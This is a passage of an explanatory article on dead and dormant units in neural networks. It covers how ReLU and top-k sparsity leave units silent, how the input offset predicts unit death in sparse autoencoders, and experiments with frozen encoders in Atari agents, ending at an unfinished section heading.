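# Dead Neurons in Neural Networks: How Sparse Activity Leaves Units Unused, and What That Does to Learning Without Forgetting

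## Units, sparse activity and learning tasks in sequence

A dead neuron, or dead unit, is an element of an artificial neural network that outputs zero for every input in the data, so it adds nothing to the network's answers. Further training does not normally repair it, because the usual training method adjusts a unit's weights only when the unit is active. Dead units occur in many kinds of network, though they matter most where researchers deliberately keep most of a layer inactive for any given input. This sparse activity helps a network learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones, but the rules that produce it also tend to leave units dead.

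### Layers, units and the training signal

A neural network consists of layers, and a layer consists of units. Each unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's input sum (many papers call it the pre-activation). The unit passes this sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

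$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i, \qquad h_i = \max(0, z_i).$$

Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. For the input (4, 1), its sum is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the unit is active and outputs 0.5. For the input (2, 1), its sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the unit is silent and outputs zero.

Training compares the network's answer with the right one and turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way. For the weight that connects input $j$ to unit $i$, the gradient is a product of three factors:

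$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\cdot s_i \cdot x_j, \qquad s_i = 1 \text{ if } z_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The middle factor is the slope of the ReLU function, which is zero when the unit is silent. The product is then zero, so the weights leading into the unit do not change. The weights leading out of it do not change either, because their gradient contains the unit's output $h_i$, which is also zero, as a factor. So an input changes a unit's weights only if it activates the unit. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, and optimisers with momentum can still move a silent unit's weights, but those changes do not depend on the current input. A unit that is silent for every input gets no gradient and stays silent unless something else shifts its input sum.

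### Sparse activity

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a layer's units is active for each input. Weight sparsity means that many of the connections are zero, though every unit may still be active. Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019) made this distinction explicitly in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*. It matters here because the two kinds of sparsity can have opposite effects on the number of dead units. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) gradually removed the smallest weights from agents that were learning several tasks at once by trial and reward. The pruned agents generally had fewer nearly silent units than unpruned ones, though the benefit varied with the architecture. This result does not show what happens in a layer where a rule silences most of the units on every input.

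The most direct rule of that sort is the top-k activation, which keeps the k largest input sums in a layer and sets the others to zero. In a layer of five units with input sums 2.1, −0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.3, ReLU alone would leave four units active. A top-2 rule keeps only the first and the fourth, so the layer outputs (2.1, 0, 0, 1.6, 0). Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, used a variant that also subtracts the largest dropped value, here 0.9, from each value kept, which gives (1.2, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). They report that the subtraction markedly improved their network's ability to learn tasks in sequence.

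A top-k rule fixes how many units are active for each input but not which ones, so two layers can be equally sparse on each input and have different numbers of dead units. In a layer of 100 units with k = 10, the same ten units might be active for every input, leaving 90 dead. If the active ten vary enough across inputs, every unit is used and none are dead.

Much of the recent work on dead units concerns sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce another network's internal activity through a hidden layer that is wider than its input but has only a few units active at a time. Ideally, each hidden unit stands for one interpretable concept, so dead units reduce the number of concepts the autoencoder can represent. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that, with identical settings, the share of dead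 units ranged from almost none to over 70% depending on the network whose activity was being reproduced.

### Learning tasks in sequence

Ordinary training shuffles all the data together. In continual learning, one network learns a sequence of tasks, or follows a stream of data that changes over time, and usually cannot go back to the earlier data. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sorted such problems by what the network has to work out for itself at test time. Suppose a network first learns to tell cats from dogs and later learns to tell cows from horses. In the task-incremental setting it knows which pair a test image comes from and only has to choose between two animals. In the class-incremental setting it does not know, so it must also tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two in the same stretch of training. (A third setting,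 domain-incremental learning, keeps the possible answers the same while the conditions change, as when a system learns to drive in one kind of weather and then in another.)

Scores depend heavily on the setting. van de Ven and colleagues split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into five pairs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units on one pair after another, with no protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy over all the pairs was 84% in the task-incremental setting, 60% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting. Training on all the digits together gave over 98% in each setting. A network that recognised only the last two digits it had seen would score about 20%.

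This collapse is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on a new one. It happens because tasks share weights. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ that multiplies an input of 1, task A requires the output 2, task B requires the output −1, and the loss is the squared error. Training on A brings the weight to 2. The gradient of B's loss there is $2(w + 1) = 6$, so one step of size 0.1 lowers the weight to 1.4. B's error falls from 9 to 5.76, and A's rises from 0 to 0.36. By the end of B's training, the weight is −1 and A's error is 9. Training on B uses no examples from A, so nothing keeps the weight near 2. Training on both tasks together would have brought the weight to 0.5, with an error of 2.25 on each.

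A large network has far more sets of weights that serve both tasks, but it still needs data from both to find them. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes the same conflict between gradients in full-size networks and a second cause of forgetting in the output layer, where training on new classes shifts the boundaries between the old classes towards the new ones.

Now suppose the toy network has two units, each with its own outgoing weight. One unit is active only for inputs from A and the other only for inputs from B. One weight goes to 2, the other to −1, and the network solves both tasks exactly. Training on B sends no gradient to A's unit. Bricken and colleagues make this basic argument for sparse activity in continual learning, for top-k networks whose units all take part in learning. A new task activates and trains a small group of units and leaves what the others store unchanged.

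Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting in that the network gets worse at learning new data, however much it remembers of the old. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a test called Continual ImageNet. They took the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photos in pairs, trained a network on 1,200 images from one pair, tested it on 200 other images from that pair, and then moved on to the next. They did not return to old pairs, so forgetting did not affect the score. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. Networks that classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks had dropped to roughly the level of a linear model by the 2,000th task, for every step size they tried.

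Forgetting old tasks and losing plasticity, the ability to learn new ones, can each occur without the other. A network whose weights are frozen after the first task forgets nothing but can't learn anything more, while one that restarts from random weights before every task learns each as well as the first but remembers none of the earlier ones. Tests with the same name can measure different failures. Most class-incremental tests withhold the old data as new classes arrive. Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old classes in their class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, so it measures plasticity and very little forgetting.

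Fixing both failures might not be enough to match ordinary training. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) stored a copy of the network after each stage of training, so that nothing it had learned was lost, and then let a simple classifier use all the copies at once. This did better than plain sequential training but worse than a network that kept training on all the data so far. Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to features that a network learns only when it trains on the data together. If that is right, even a sparse layer that protected its old units perfectly could not match joint training.

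### Counting the units that do little

A live unit is active for at least some inputs in the data, and a dead unit for none. That leaves out how much a live unit does, and two measures fill the gap. The first is the firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which a unit is active. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, estimate it for a ReLU unit from a batch of $n$ inputs:

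$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} [z_i(x_j) > 0],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the input sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A dead unit has a firing rate of zero. At the other end are always-on units, with rates near 100%. Gradient still flows through an always-on unit, but it passes its input sum on unchanged nearly every time, so it behaves like a plain linear function and its threshold no longer separates one input from another.

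The second measure is the dormancy score, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It divides a unit's mean absolute output over the data by the average of that quantity across the layer's $H$ units:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}.$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$. The scores in a layer average 1 under this formula, so $\tau = 0.1$ picks out units with at most a tenth of the layer's average output. Sokar and colleagues write that the scores sum to 1, but that would require also dividing by $H$.

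An invented layer of five units and four inputs shows how the two measures come apart.

| Unit | Outputs for the four inputs | Firing rate | Dormancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 100% | 2 |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 50% | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 3.84, 0 | 25% | 0.96 |
| D | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 100% | 0.04 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 |

Unit D is always on according to its firing rate, but its score makes it dormant at a threshold of 0.1. Robine and colleagues point out more generally that a firing rate of zero is sufficient for dormancy but not necessary.

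With a threshold of 0 or 0.025, the layer has one dormant unit, and with 0.1 it has two. Sokar and colleagues used all three values in one paper: 0 for their first measurements, 0.025 for an early demonstration of their repair method, and 0.1 for the main experiments because it gave the best performance. Robine and colleagues used 0.01. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) counts units whose activation falls below a small fixed number, such as 0.00001, without comparing them to the rest of the layer. If every output in the table were 10,000 times smaller, the dormancy scores would stay the same, but unit D would fall below that cut-off. Dohare and colleagues count units that are active less than 1% of the time, so some of the units in their "dead" column are not strictly dead.

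The data sample matters as much as the threshold. On the first two inputs alone, unit C is also silent, which doubles the dead share of the layer from one in five to two in five. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of dead units in an untrained ReLU sparse autoencoder, and the result depends on the number of inputs counted. If the average input's distance from zero is three times the typical spread of the inputs, the formula gives about 15% dead on a sample of 1,000 inputs and about 8% on a sample of 100,000, for the same weights. Sample sizes vary even more in practice. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) labels a unit dead if it has stayed out of the top k for the last 5,000,000 inputs. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a window of 32 training steps of 1,024 inputs each, or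 about 33,000 inputs, for full-size networks. A percentage of dead units therefore means little without its sample and threshold, and comparing percentages across papers is risky. In continual learning, it also matters which task's data is used, since a unit that is silent on the current task may be active on an earlier one.

Sparse activity protects old knowledge by limiting each change to a few units, but this requires other units to be available for new tasks. If the top-k selection picks the same few units on every input, the rest of the layer gets no gradient, and a new task has to train the units that store what was learned on old tasks. The question is whether a layer can activate only a few units for each input and still use all of them across inputs, and what drawbacks come with keeping them all in use.

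## How a unit falls silent and stays silent

Top-k layers often end up with the same few units active for every input. One cause is that silent units receive no gradient, so they stay silent. The other is the direction of a unit's initial weights relative to the data.

### Why the gradient is exactly zero

For a single input, the gradient contains the factor $s_i$, which acts as a switch: 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent. The same holds under a top-k rule, except that the switch is on only if the input sum is also among the k largest. For a whole dataset, let the loss $L$ be the average of the losses $\ell_n$ on $N$ inputs, and let $v_{mi}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to output $o_m$. The chain rule then gives

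$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_m \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial o_m}\,v_{mi}\Big]\, s_i(x_n)\, x_{nj}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which the loss on input $n$ would change if the unit's output rose. It need not be zero for a dead unit, and the network might do much better if the unit became active. But $s_i(x_n)$ is 0 for every input, so every term in the sum vanishes. The gradient for the bias is the same sum without $x_{nj}$, so it vanishes too. (The switch itself has no useful slope, since it is flat except where it jumps.)

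A ReLU unit can stay silent even when activating it would reduce the error. For example, a network might have one ReLU unit with weight $w = -1$, no bias, and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and a target output of 1 for the inputs 1 and 2. The unit's input sums are −1 and −2, so the network outputs 0 both times and the average squared error is 1. With $w = 1$, the outputs would be 0.5 and 1, and the error would drop to 0.125. Gradient descent can't reach that weight because the error is exactly 1 for every $w$ between −1 and 0, so the gradient is zero and $w$ doesn't change.

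As long as the layer's inputs stay the same, a silent unit's gradient stays zero. Weight decay cannot revive a unit without a bias, because shrinking all its weights by the same factor does not change the sign of its weighted sum. Only a change outside the unit can revive it, such as a change in the outputs of the layer below or in a bias that all the units share. Under a top-k rule, the weighted sums of the active units may also fall far enough for other units to enter the top k.

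### Too low for the threshold or too low for the competition

A unit can be silent on every input because its input sum never exceeds the ReLU threshold of zero, which Simon and colleagues call "dead-by-ReLU". Or its sum may be positive, perhaps often, but never among the k largest, which they call "dead-by-TopK".

Four units and a narrow range of inputs are enough to produce both. In this example, every input is a vector of length 1 in the plane, pointing between 0 and 20 degrees. The units have no biases, and their weight vectors have length 1 and point at 10, 40, 90 and 180 degrees. Each unit's input sum is then the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weight vector.

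| Unit's weights | Input sums over all inputs | ReLU only | Top-1 | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 to 1.00 | live | live | live |
| 40° | 0.77 to 0.94 | live | dead | live |
| 90° | 0.00 to 0.34 | live | dead | dead |
| 180° | −1.00 to −0.94 | dead | dead | dead |

With ReLU alone, only the unit that points away from the data is dead. Under top-1, only the unit at 10 degrees is ever active, because its lowest sum (0.98) is above the highest sum of the unit at 40 degrees (0.94). Under top-2, the unit at 40 degrees is active too, but the unit at 90 degrees stays dead even though its sum is positive for nearly every input. Raising k to 3 would make that unit active as well. The unit at 180 degrees would stay dead for any k if the rule discards negative sums.

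Bricken and colleagues ruled out one of the two routes by keeping all weights and inputs non-negative. No input sum in their layer could be negative, so every dead unit must have lost the competition. Their inputs and weights also have length 1, as in the angle example, and they give a matching explanation, that only the units whose random starting weights lie closest to the data ever reach the top k, while the rest never fire.

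### Why the winners keep winning

The competition is older than top-k layers. In competitive learning, a method for finding groups in unlabelled data, a cluster of units competes for each input and only the winner learns. David Rumelhart and David Zipser analysed a simple version in a 1985 paper, which Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) reprinted in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Inputs there are patterns of active and inactive lines, and the weights of each unit add up to 1. A unit's response $r$ is the total weight it has on the active lines. The winner gives up a fraction $g$ of the weight on each of its lines and spreads what it has collected evenly over the active ones. Its response to the same pattern therefore changes to

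$$r' = (1-g)\,r + g = r + g(1-r).$$

With $g = 0.1$, a response of 0.4 becomes 0.46. The losers' weights do not change, so the winner's lead grows on that pattern and tends to grow on similar ones.

Rumelhart and Zipser encountered dead units when they showed the network pictures of letters on a grid of 7 by 14 points. Many points were never active, so a unit might by chance start with most of its weight on those points, never win, and never learn. They tried two fixes. One let the losing units learn too, about ten times more slowly than the winner, and the other lowered a unit's threshold each time it lost.

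Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early learning network called the perceptron, had met a related failure decades before. When he tried to have a perceptron sort patterns into two classes without a teacher, one class eventually took every pattern because the weights of the larger class grew without limit. Rosenblatt fixed this by shrinking all the weights a little at each step. Rumelhart and Zipser's rule that each unit's weights total 1 similarly limits growth, but it doesn't help a unit that never wins, because that unit's weights don't change.

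Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in networks that learn by gradient descent. Their autoencoder has no ReLU and keeps the k largest input sums, whatever their sign, so a unit can die only by failing to rank among them. With k = 15 on handwritten digits, individual units became attached to groups of training images within the first few passes through the data, much as in k-means clustering. In later passes, those same units were selected and strengthened, and the others got no updates. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with a larger k, which gave every unit a fair chance of selection early on.

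Two other kinds of model fail in the same way. A vector-quantised model replaces each input with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. This is top-1 selection, so an entry that is never the nearest does not get updated. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to one or a few of its sub-networks, and an expert that never gets an input learns nothing from the data. When discussing dead units, Bricken and colleagues cite the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, for the problem, and a vector-quantised autoencoder for one way to get every unit active at the start.

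Unlike the competitive learning rule, gradient descent moves the winners' weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, which sometimes makes their input sums smaller. The winners' lead can then shrink enough for some of the losers to become winners.

### Dead before the first training step

Simon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of language, vision, protein and genomic models. In the worst cases, most of the units were already dead before training began. The team had first suspected that unusual inputs were spoiling the gradients and gradually breaking the training.

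Their autoencoder computes the input sums as $z = W(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}$, where $W$ contains the weights of all the units, $b$ is a bias that every unit shares, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ contains one bias per unit. Both biases start at zero, so at first $z_i = w_i \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the average input, this sum splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

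The shift is the same for every input, so only the signal depends on what the input contains. Suppose one number in the input is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A unit with a weight of 0.01 on the large number gets a shift of +10 and is active for nearly every input, while a unit with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and is never active. Only units with a weight near zero on that number still respond to the content of the input.

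The offset γ measures how badly the shift drowns out the signal:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension of the input and the double bars denote a vector's length. In the angle example, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 20 degrees, γ is about 10.

From γ, Simon and colleagues derive how many units are dead at the start. Each unit's starting weights form a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Across units, the shift then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. The signal also has mean zero, and its standard deviation is $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal that a unit can expect is about $C$ of its standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable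 falls below $a$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A unit is dead if its shift is so negative that even this largest signal cannot lift the sum above zero, which has the probability

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ cancels out. The number of units also cancels out, so the same share of units die this way in a wider layer.

For the top-k rule the bar is higher. If γ is large, the shifts differ between units far more than the signals can make up for, so nearly the same k units win on every input. The bar is then roughly the shift that only k of the $n$ units exceed. In standard deviations, this is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$, and the same argument gives

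$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give the following shares.

| Offset γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the units in the middle one, since a unit that is never positive never gets into the top 64. At γ = 5, about 74% of the units have a positive sum for some input but never reach the top 64. At γ = 15 this group is smaller, about 59%, because more units are never positive. The limit for the threshold is 50% because half of all random weight vectors point away from the mean. In the limit for the competition, the same 64 units win on every input and the other 8,128 are dead.

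A smaller k raises $t_k$, which raises the death rate. At γ = 5, the formula gives about 75% dead for k = 512 and 98% for k = 16. Sparser layers also seem to have more trouble with dead units during training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* reports that autoencoders with a low k needed far more data to revive their dead units, especially when the hidden layer was large. Some never revived all of them, even though the training included an extra loss for that purpose.

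### How well the formulas hold

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data in which they could set γ directly. Each input was a random mixture of five out of 100 fixed directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant in one dimension. The share of dead units rose each time they raised the constant. The threshold formula closely matched the measured rates, and the top-k formula became accurate above γ of about 3. Changing the spread of the inputs while keeping the constant fixed gave the same curves, so the share of dead units depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread, not on the size of the mean alone.

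The test on real activity covered 454 model-layer combinations, with no parameters fitted to the results. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead units was 0.82 for the threshold route and 0.89 for the top-k route, where 1 would mean that γ and the share of dead units put the layers in exactly the same order. Rank correlation measures only the order, but some of the predicted percentages were also close. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and an early layer of ESM3, a protein language model, both have γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of units dead, as the formula predicts.

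These correlations depend on rescaling each input before computing γ. Simon and colleagues did this because some models produce inputs of very different lengths, and the long ones inflate the measured spread without changing which units win on a given input. Without the rescaling, the correlation across the layers of one vision model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, so layers with a higher measured γ tended to have fewer dead units.

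The approximation fails in several places:

- Real signals sometimes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3 the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, which was enough to activate units that the formula counts as dead. Some layers of ESM3 and its relative ESM2 had 5–15% fewer units dead at the threshold than predicted, so that formula is better read as an upper bound.
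- The top-k formula assumes that the bar is the same for every input. At a small offset this is wrong, because signals can then reorder the units.
- Neither formula takes account of the directions in which the inputs vary. If nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, many units can be dead even at γ = 0.

The formulas also describe only random starting weights. They do not give the number of units still dead after training, which depends on how the units become active again.

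### Why some dead units come back quickly and others hardly at all

With artificial data at γ = 20, units that had lost the competition for the top k mostly revived within about 200,000 training steps. The active units at first increased their outputs to reproduce the large constant part of the input. Once they had captured it, their outputs fell, which lowered the threshold for the top k and let silent units become active again.

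Units that had never had a positive sum recovered far more slowly, because only a change in the shared bias $b$ could revive them. If $b$ moves towards the mean $\mu$, the shift shrinks and their sums rise towards zero. When Simon and colleagues held $b$ fixed during training, these units never revived, while units that had lost the competition revived almost as before.

The time the bias takes to reach the mean depends on γ. With γ ≤ 5, it had covered about 99% of the distance after 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ ≥ 30, where 75–90% of the units were still dead.

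The bias learns slowly partly because the gradient of an ordinary weight contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the mean, while the gradient of the bias does not. The active units therefore capture the mean first, which removes most of the error that was pushing the bias in the right direction. With all weights frozen and γ at 20, the bias reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps. When the weights trained alongside it, the bias had reached only 87% after a million steps.

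The size of the mean input matters for recovery even when γ is the same. AlphaFold3 and the early ESM3 layer both started with about 98% of their units dead, but AlphaFold3's mean input vector is about 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, the dead share had fallen to 83% in ESM3 but was still 98% in AlphaFold3.

The fall in the bar also kills units, because the outputs of many active units drop at the same time and some go below zero, which leaves them dead at the threshold. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals during the period of rapid change, and at 30 or more they cancelled nearly all of them. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of units dead by competition fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead at the threshold rose by 76. The total hardly changed, so it did not reveal either shift.

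This explains what Simon and colleagues found about auxiliary losses, the usual tool for reviving units in sparse autoencoders. The most common one, AuxK, trains dead units to reproduce the error left by the live ones. It applies ReLU first, so a unit whose sum is negative still gets no gradient from it. AuxK helped a lot at moderate offsets by keeping the sums of units that had lost the competition from falling below zero while the bar was dropping. It did not make the bias learn faster. At an offset of 30 or more, most of the units dead at the threshold had been dead from the start, and AuxK made little difference.

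Ghost gradients, another method that gives silent units an artificial training signal, did not fix these deaths either. Simon and colleagues suspect that the signal is too weak because it shrinks exponentially as a unit's sum falls further below zero, but they have not confirmed this.

### Subtracting the mean, and what is left

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues set the shared bias to the centre of the inputs before training, so that the shift is zero from the first step. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of dead units at the start from 98% to under 5%. In a middle layer of ESM3 with γ of about 8, about 75% of units were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, while subtracting the mean kept the share near zero throughout. The share barely changed for models with a small offset, such as the language model GPT-2, as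 the theory predicts.

The revived units were useful. In ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts matched at least one unit. An autoencoder with 2,048 units captured 100 concepts when the mean was subtracted, while one with 8,192 units captured 73 without the subtraction.

The share of units that were dead at the start depended on which centre was subtracted from the inputs. In four of the models, a few extremely long input vectors pull the arithmetic mean far from the typical input. In a layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the arithmetic mean raised the share of dead units at the start from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs, reduced it to zero.

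In the angle example, centring the inputs by subtracting their mean leaves them in a short arc around zero. All four units now have a positive sum for some inputs, even the unit at 180 degrees (for inputs above about 12 degrees), so ReLU alone leaves no unit dead. Under top-1, three units are live instead of one. The centred inputs vary almost entirely along one direction, and the unit at 90 degrees is nearly in line with it, so its sum varies by far the most. It wins for nearly all inputs above 10 degrees. The unit at 180 degrees has a positive sum only for inputs where the 90-degree unit's sum is higher, so it never wins and stays dead under top-1.

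Centring does not fix dead units caused by inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, is the extreme case. In the layer that Simon and colleagues studied, four of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. Centring lowered the share of units dead at the start of training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. In early layers of four other models, 20–26% of units were dead at the start even after centring. Whitening, which rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction, reduced this share to zero in every layer they tried.

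However, whitening changes what the autoencoder learns by making it reproduce directions that hardly vary as faithfully as those that vary a thousand times more. Simon and colleagues suggest whitening only when the variance is so concentrated that the effective number of directions the inputs use is below about 2% of the available dimensions. This cut-off includes all five problem layers, but also three layers that had at most 2.3% of their units dead after centring alone, so it would sometimes lead to unnecessary whitening. Neither centring nor whitening protects units that are live at the start and die later, for example because the learning rate is too high.

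## How live units die during training

A live ReLU unit can die during training if its average input sum, $m = w\cdot\mu + b$, sinks too far below zero for any input to activate it (μ is again the layer's average input). Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, split the change in $m$ over one training step into three parts:

$$\Delta m = \Delta w\cdot\mu + \Delta b + w_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta\mu.$$

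The first part comes from the unit's own weights and the second from its bias. The third comes from the layers below, whose training changes the average input. The equation is exact for any optimiser.

Each part can raise the sum as well as lower it, but dead units accumulate anyway, because a unit that has gone silent on all inputs stops learning. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a one-way boundary and tests the idea in small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, but the noise reaches only active units. Updates made of this noise alone killed about as many units as ordinary training. Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of silent units, killed far fewer. In ResNet-18, a larger image network, the number of dead units jumped early in training and few recovered.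 Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, led to more deaths.

### How far one step can push a unit

Many of the networks in this section train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. Adam keeps a running average of a weight's gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so the size of the gradient cancels out. If gradients arrive steadily, each weight moves by at most about the learning rate η per step.

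Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, extends this to a whole unit. If a unit has $n$ inputs and the changes to all its weights push the input sum in the same direction, one step moves the sum by about $\eta n$ times the typical size of an input. Norton relies on earlier measurements showing that weight changes do line up with the inputs early in training. With non-negative inputs, such as the outputs of a ReLU layer, this happens because the gradient of each weight for a single example is the unit's error signal times one input, so no two gradients can have opposite signs.

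Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs that are always close to 1, the learning rate is 0.001, and the input sum lies between 0.2 and 0.8 across the data. One downward step lowers the sum by about 1 on every example, to between −0.8 and −0.2, and the unit dies. With 10 inputs, the same step would lower the sum by only 0.01.

The offset matters here too. The step kills the unit because all the inputs are close to the same point, so it lowers the sum for all of them. If the inputs were scattered around zero, the same weight change would lower the sum for some and raise it for others.

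### Agents with a frozen encoder

Norton, an independent researcher, tested both the offset and the step size in agents that learn Atari games by trial and reward. An encoder of three convolutional layers turns each screen (a stack of four frames) into 3,136 numbers, which feed into two trained layers of 64 units each. The encoder keeps its random starting weights, so the inputs to the first trained layer, which has ReLU units, do not change during training, and Norton could measure their offset beforehand.

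The median offset over 24 random encoders was 27.5 in Pong, where agents ended training with 1–11 live units; 2.9 in Breakout, where they ended with 15–21; and 1.3 in Space Invaders, where they ended with 35–44. A random encoder passes on roughly the offset of the screens, because random weights treat the constant and varying parts of a picture alike. Pong's offset is large because most of its screen is a bright background that never changes. Norton's formula predicts the offset after a random encoder from only sample inputs and the layer sizes, and it came within 25% of the measured median in all 44 conditions.

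Three games differ in many ways, so Norton then changed the offset within a game by subtracting the average screen from every screen. The table gives the lowest and highest values over six encoders after 50 million steps. A unit counts as live if its input sum is positive on at least 1% of a set of saved screens.

| | Frozen encoder | Frozen encoder, average screen subtracted | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
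| Pong: offset | 23.9–34.3 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pong: live units of 64 | 3–6 | 59–63 | 63–64 |
| Pong: steps to a training score of 18 | not reached | 3.3–4.6 million | 2.8–4.6 million |
| Breakout: offset | 13.0–18.5 | 2.9–4.2 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Breakout: live units of 64 | 9–26 | 30–37 | 43–55 |
| Breakout: average training score | 15–27 | 21–24 | 219–241 |

To check that the offset was responsible and not the changed pictures, Norton kept the Pong screens unchanged and added a fixed vector to the encoder's output. A vector that lowered the offset left 56–63 units alive, and one that raised it left 2 or 3.

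In Breakout, subtracting the average screen kept more units alive, but the average score did not clearly change, and the frozen encoder stayed about 200 points behind the trained one. This may or may not be because part of the offset remained. All 24 agents with a raised offset ended with fewer live units than any of the six unaltered agents. Their medians were 2 or fewer, compared with 16 for the unaltered agents. But the rank correlation between offset and live units was −0.75, weaker than the −0.8 Norton had set in advance as the passing threshold.

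Outside games, a higher offset also left fewer live units. In small image classifiers with a frozen encoder, raising the median offset from 1.1 to 3.3 reduced the median number of live units from 58 to 19 out of 64, although accuracy rose from 93% to 96%. In a recurrent network with fixed random weights that fed a trained layer, the rank correlation between the offset and the number of live units was −0.91.

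The best evidence on when units die comes from sparse autoencoders that Norton trained on GPT-2's activity. At a learning rate of 0.001, the median share of dead units after training was 0.2% at the natural offset, 23% at twice that offset, 84% at four times and 99% at eight times. Norton kept the overall size of the inputs fixed, so larger inputs cannot explain the rise. At the two highest offsets, most of the units that ended up dead were alive at the start, and most of those died by step 50.

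The autoencoders' loss also includes a penalty on activity. This penalty weighed more heavily as the offset rose, because the varying part of the inputs shrank. When Norton matched the penalty to the varying part or removed it, the share of dead units still rose overall with the offset, though not at every level. Without a penalty, the share was already high at the natural offset, and Norton could not explain why.

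### Testing the step size

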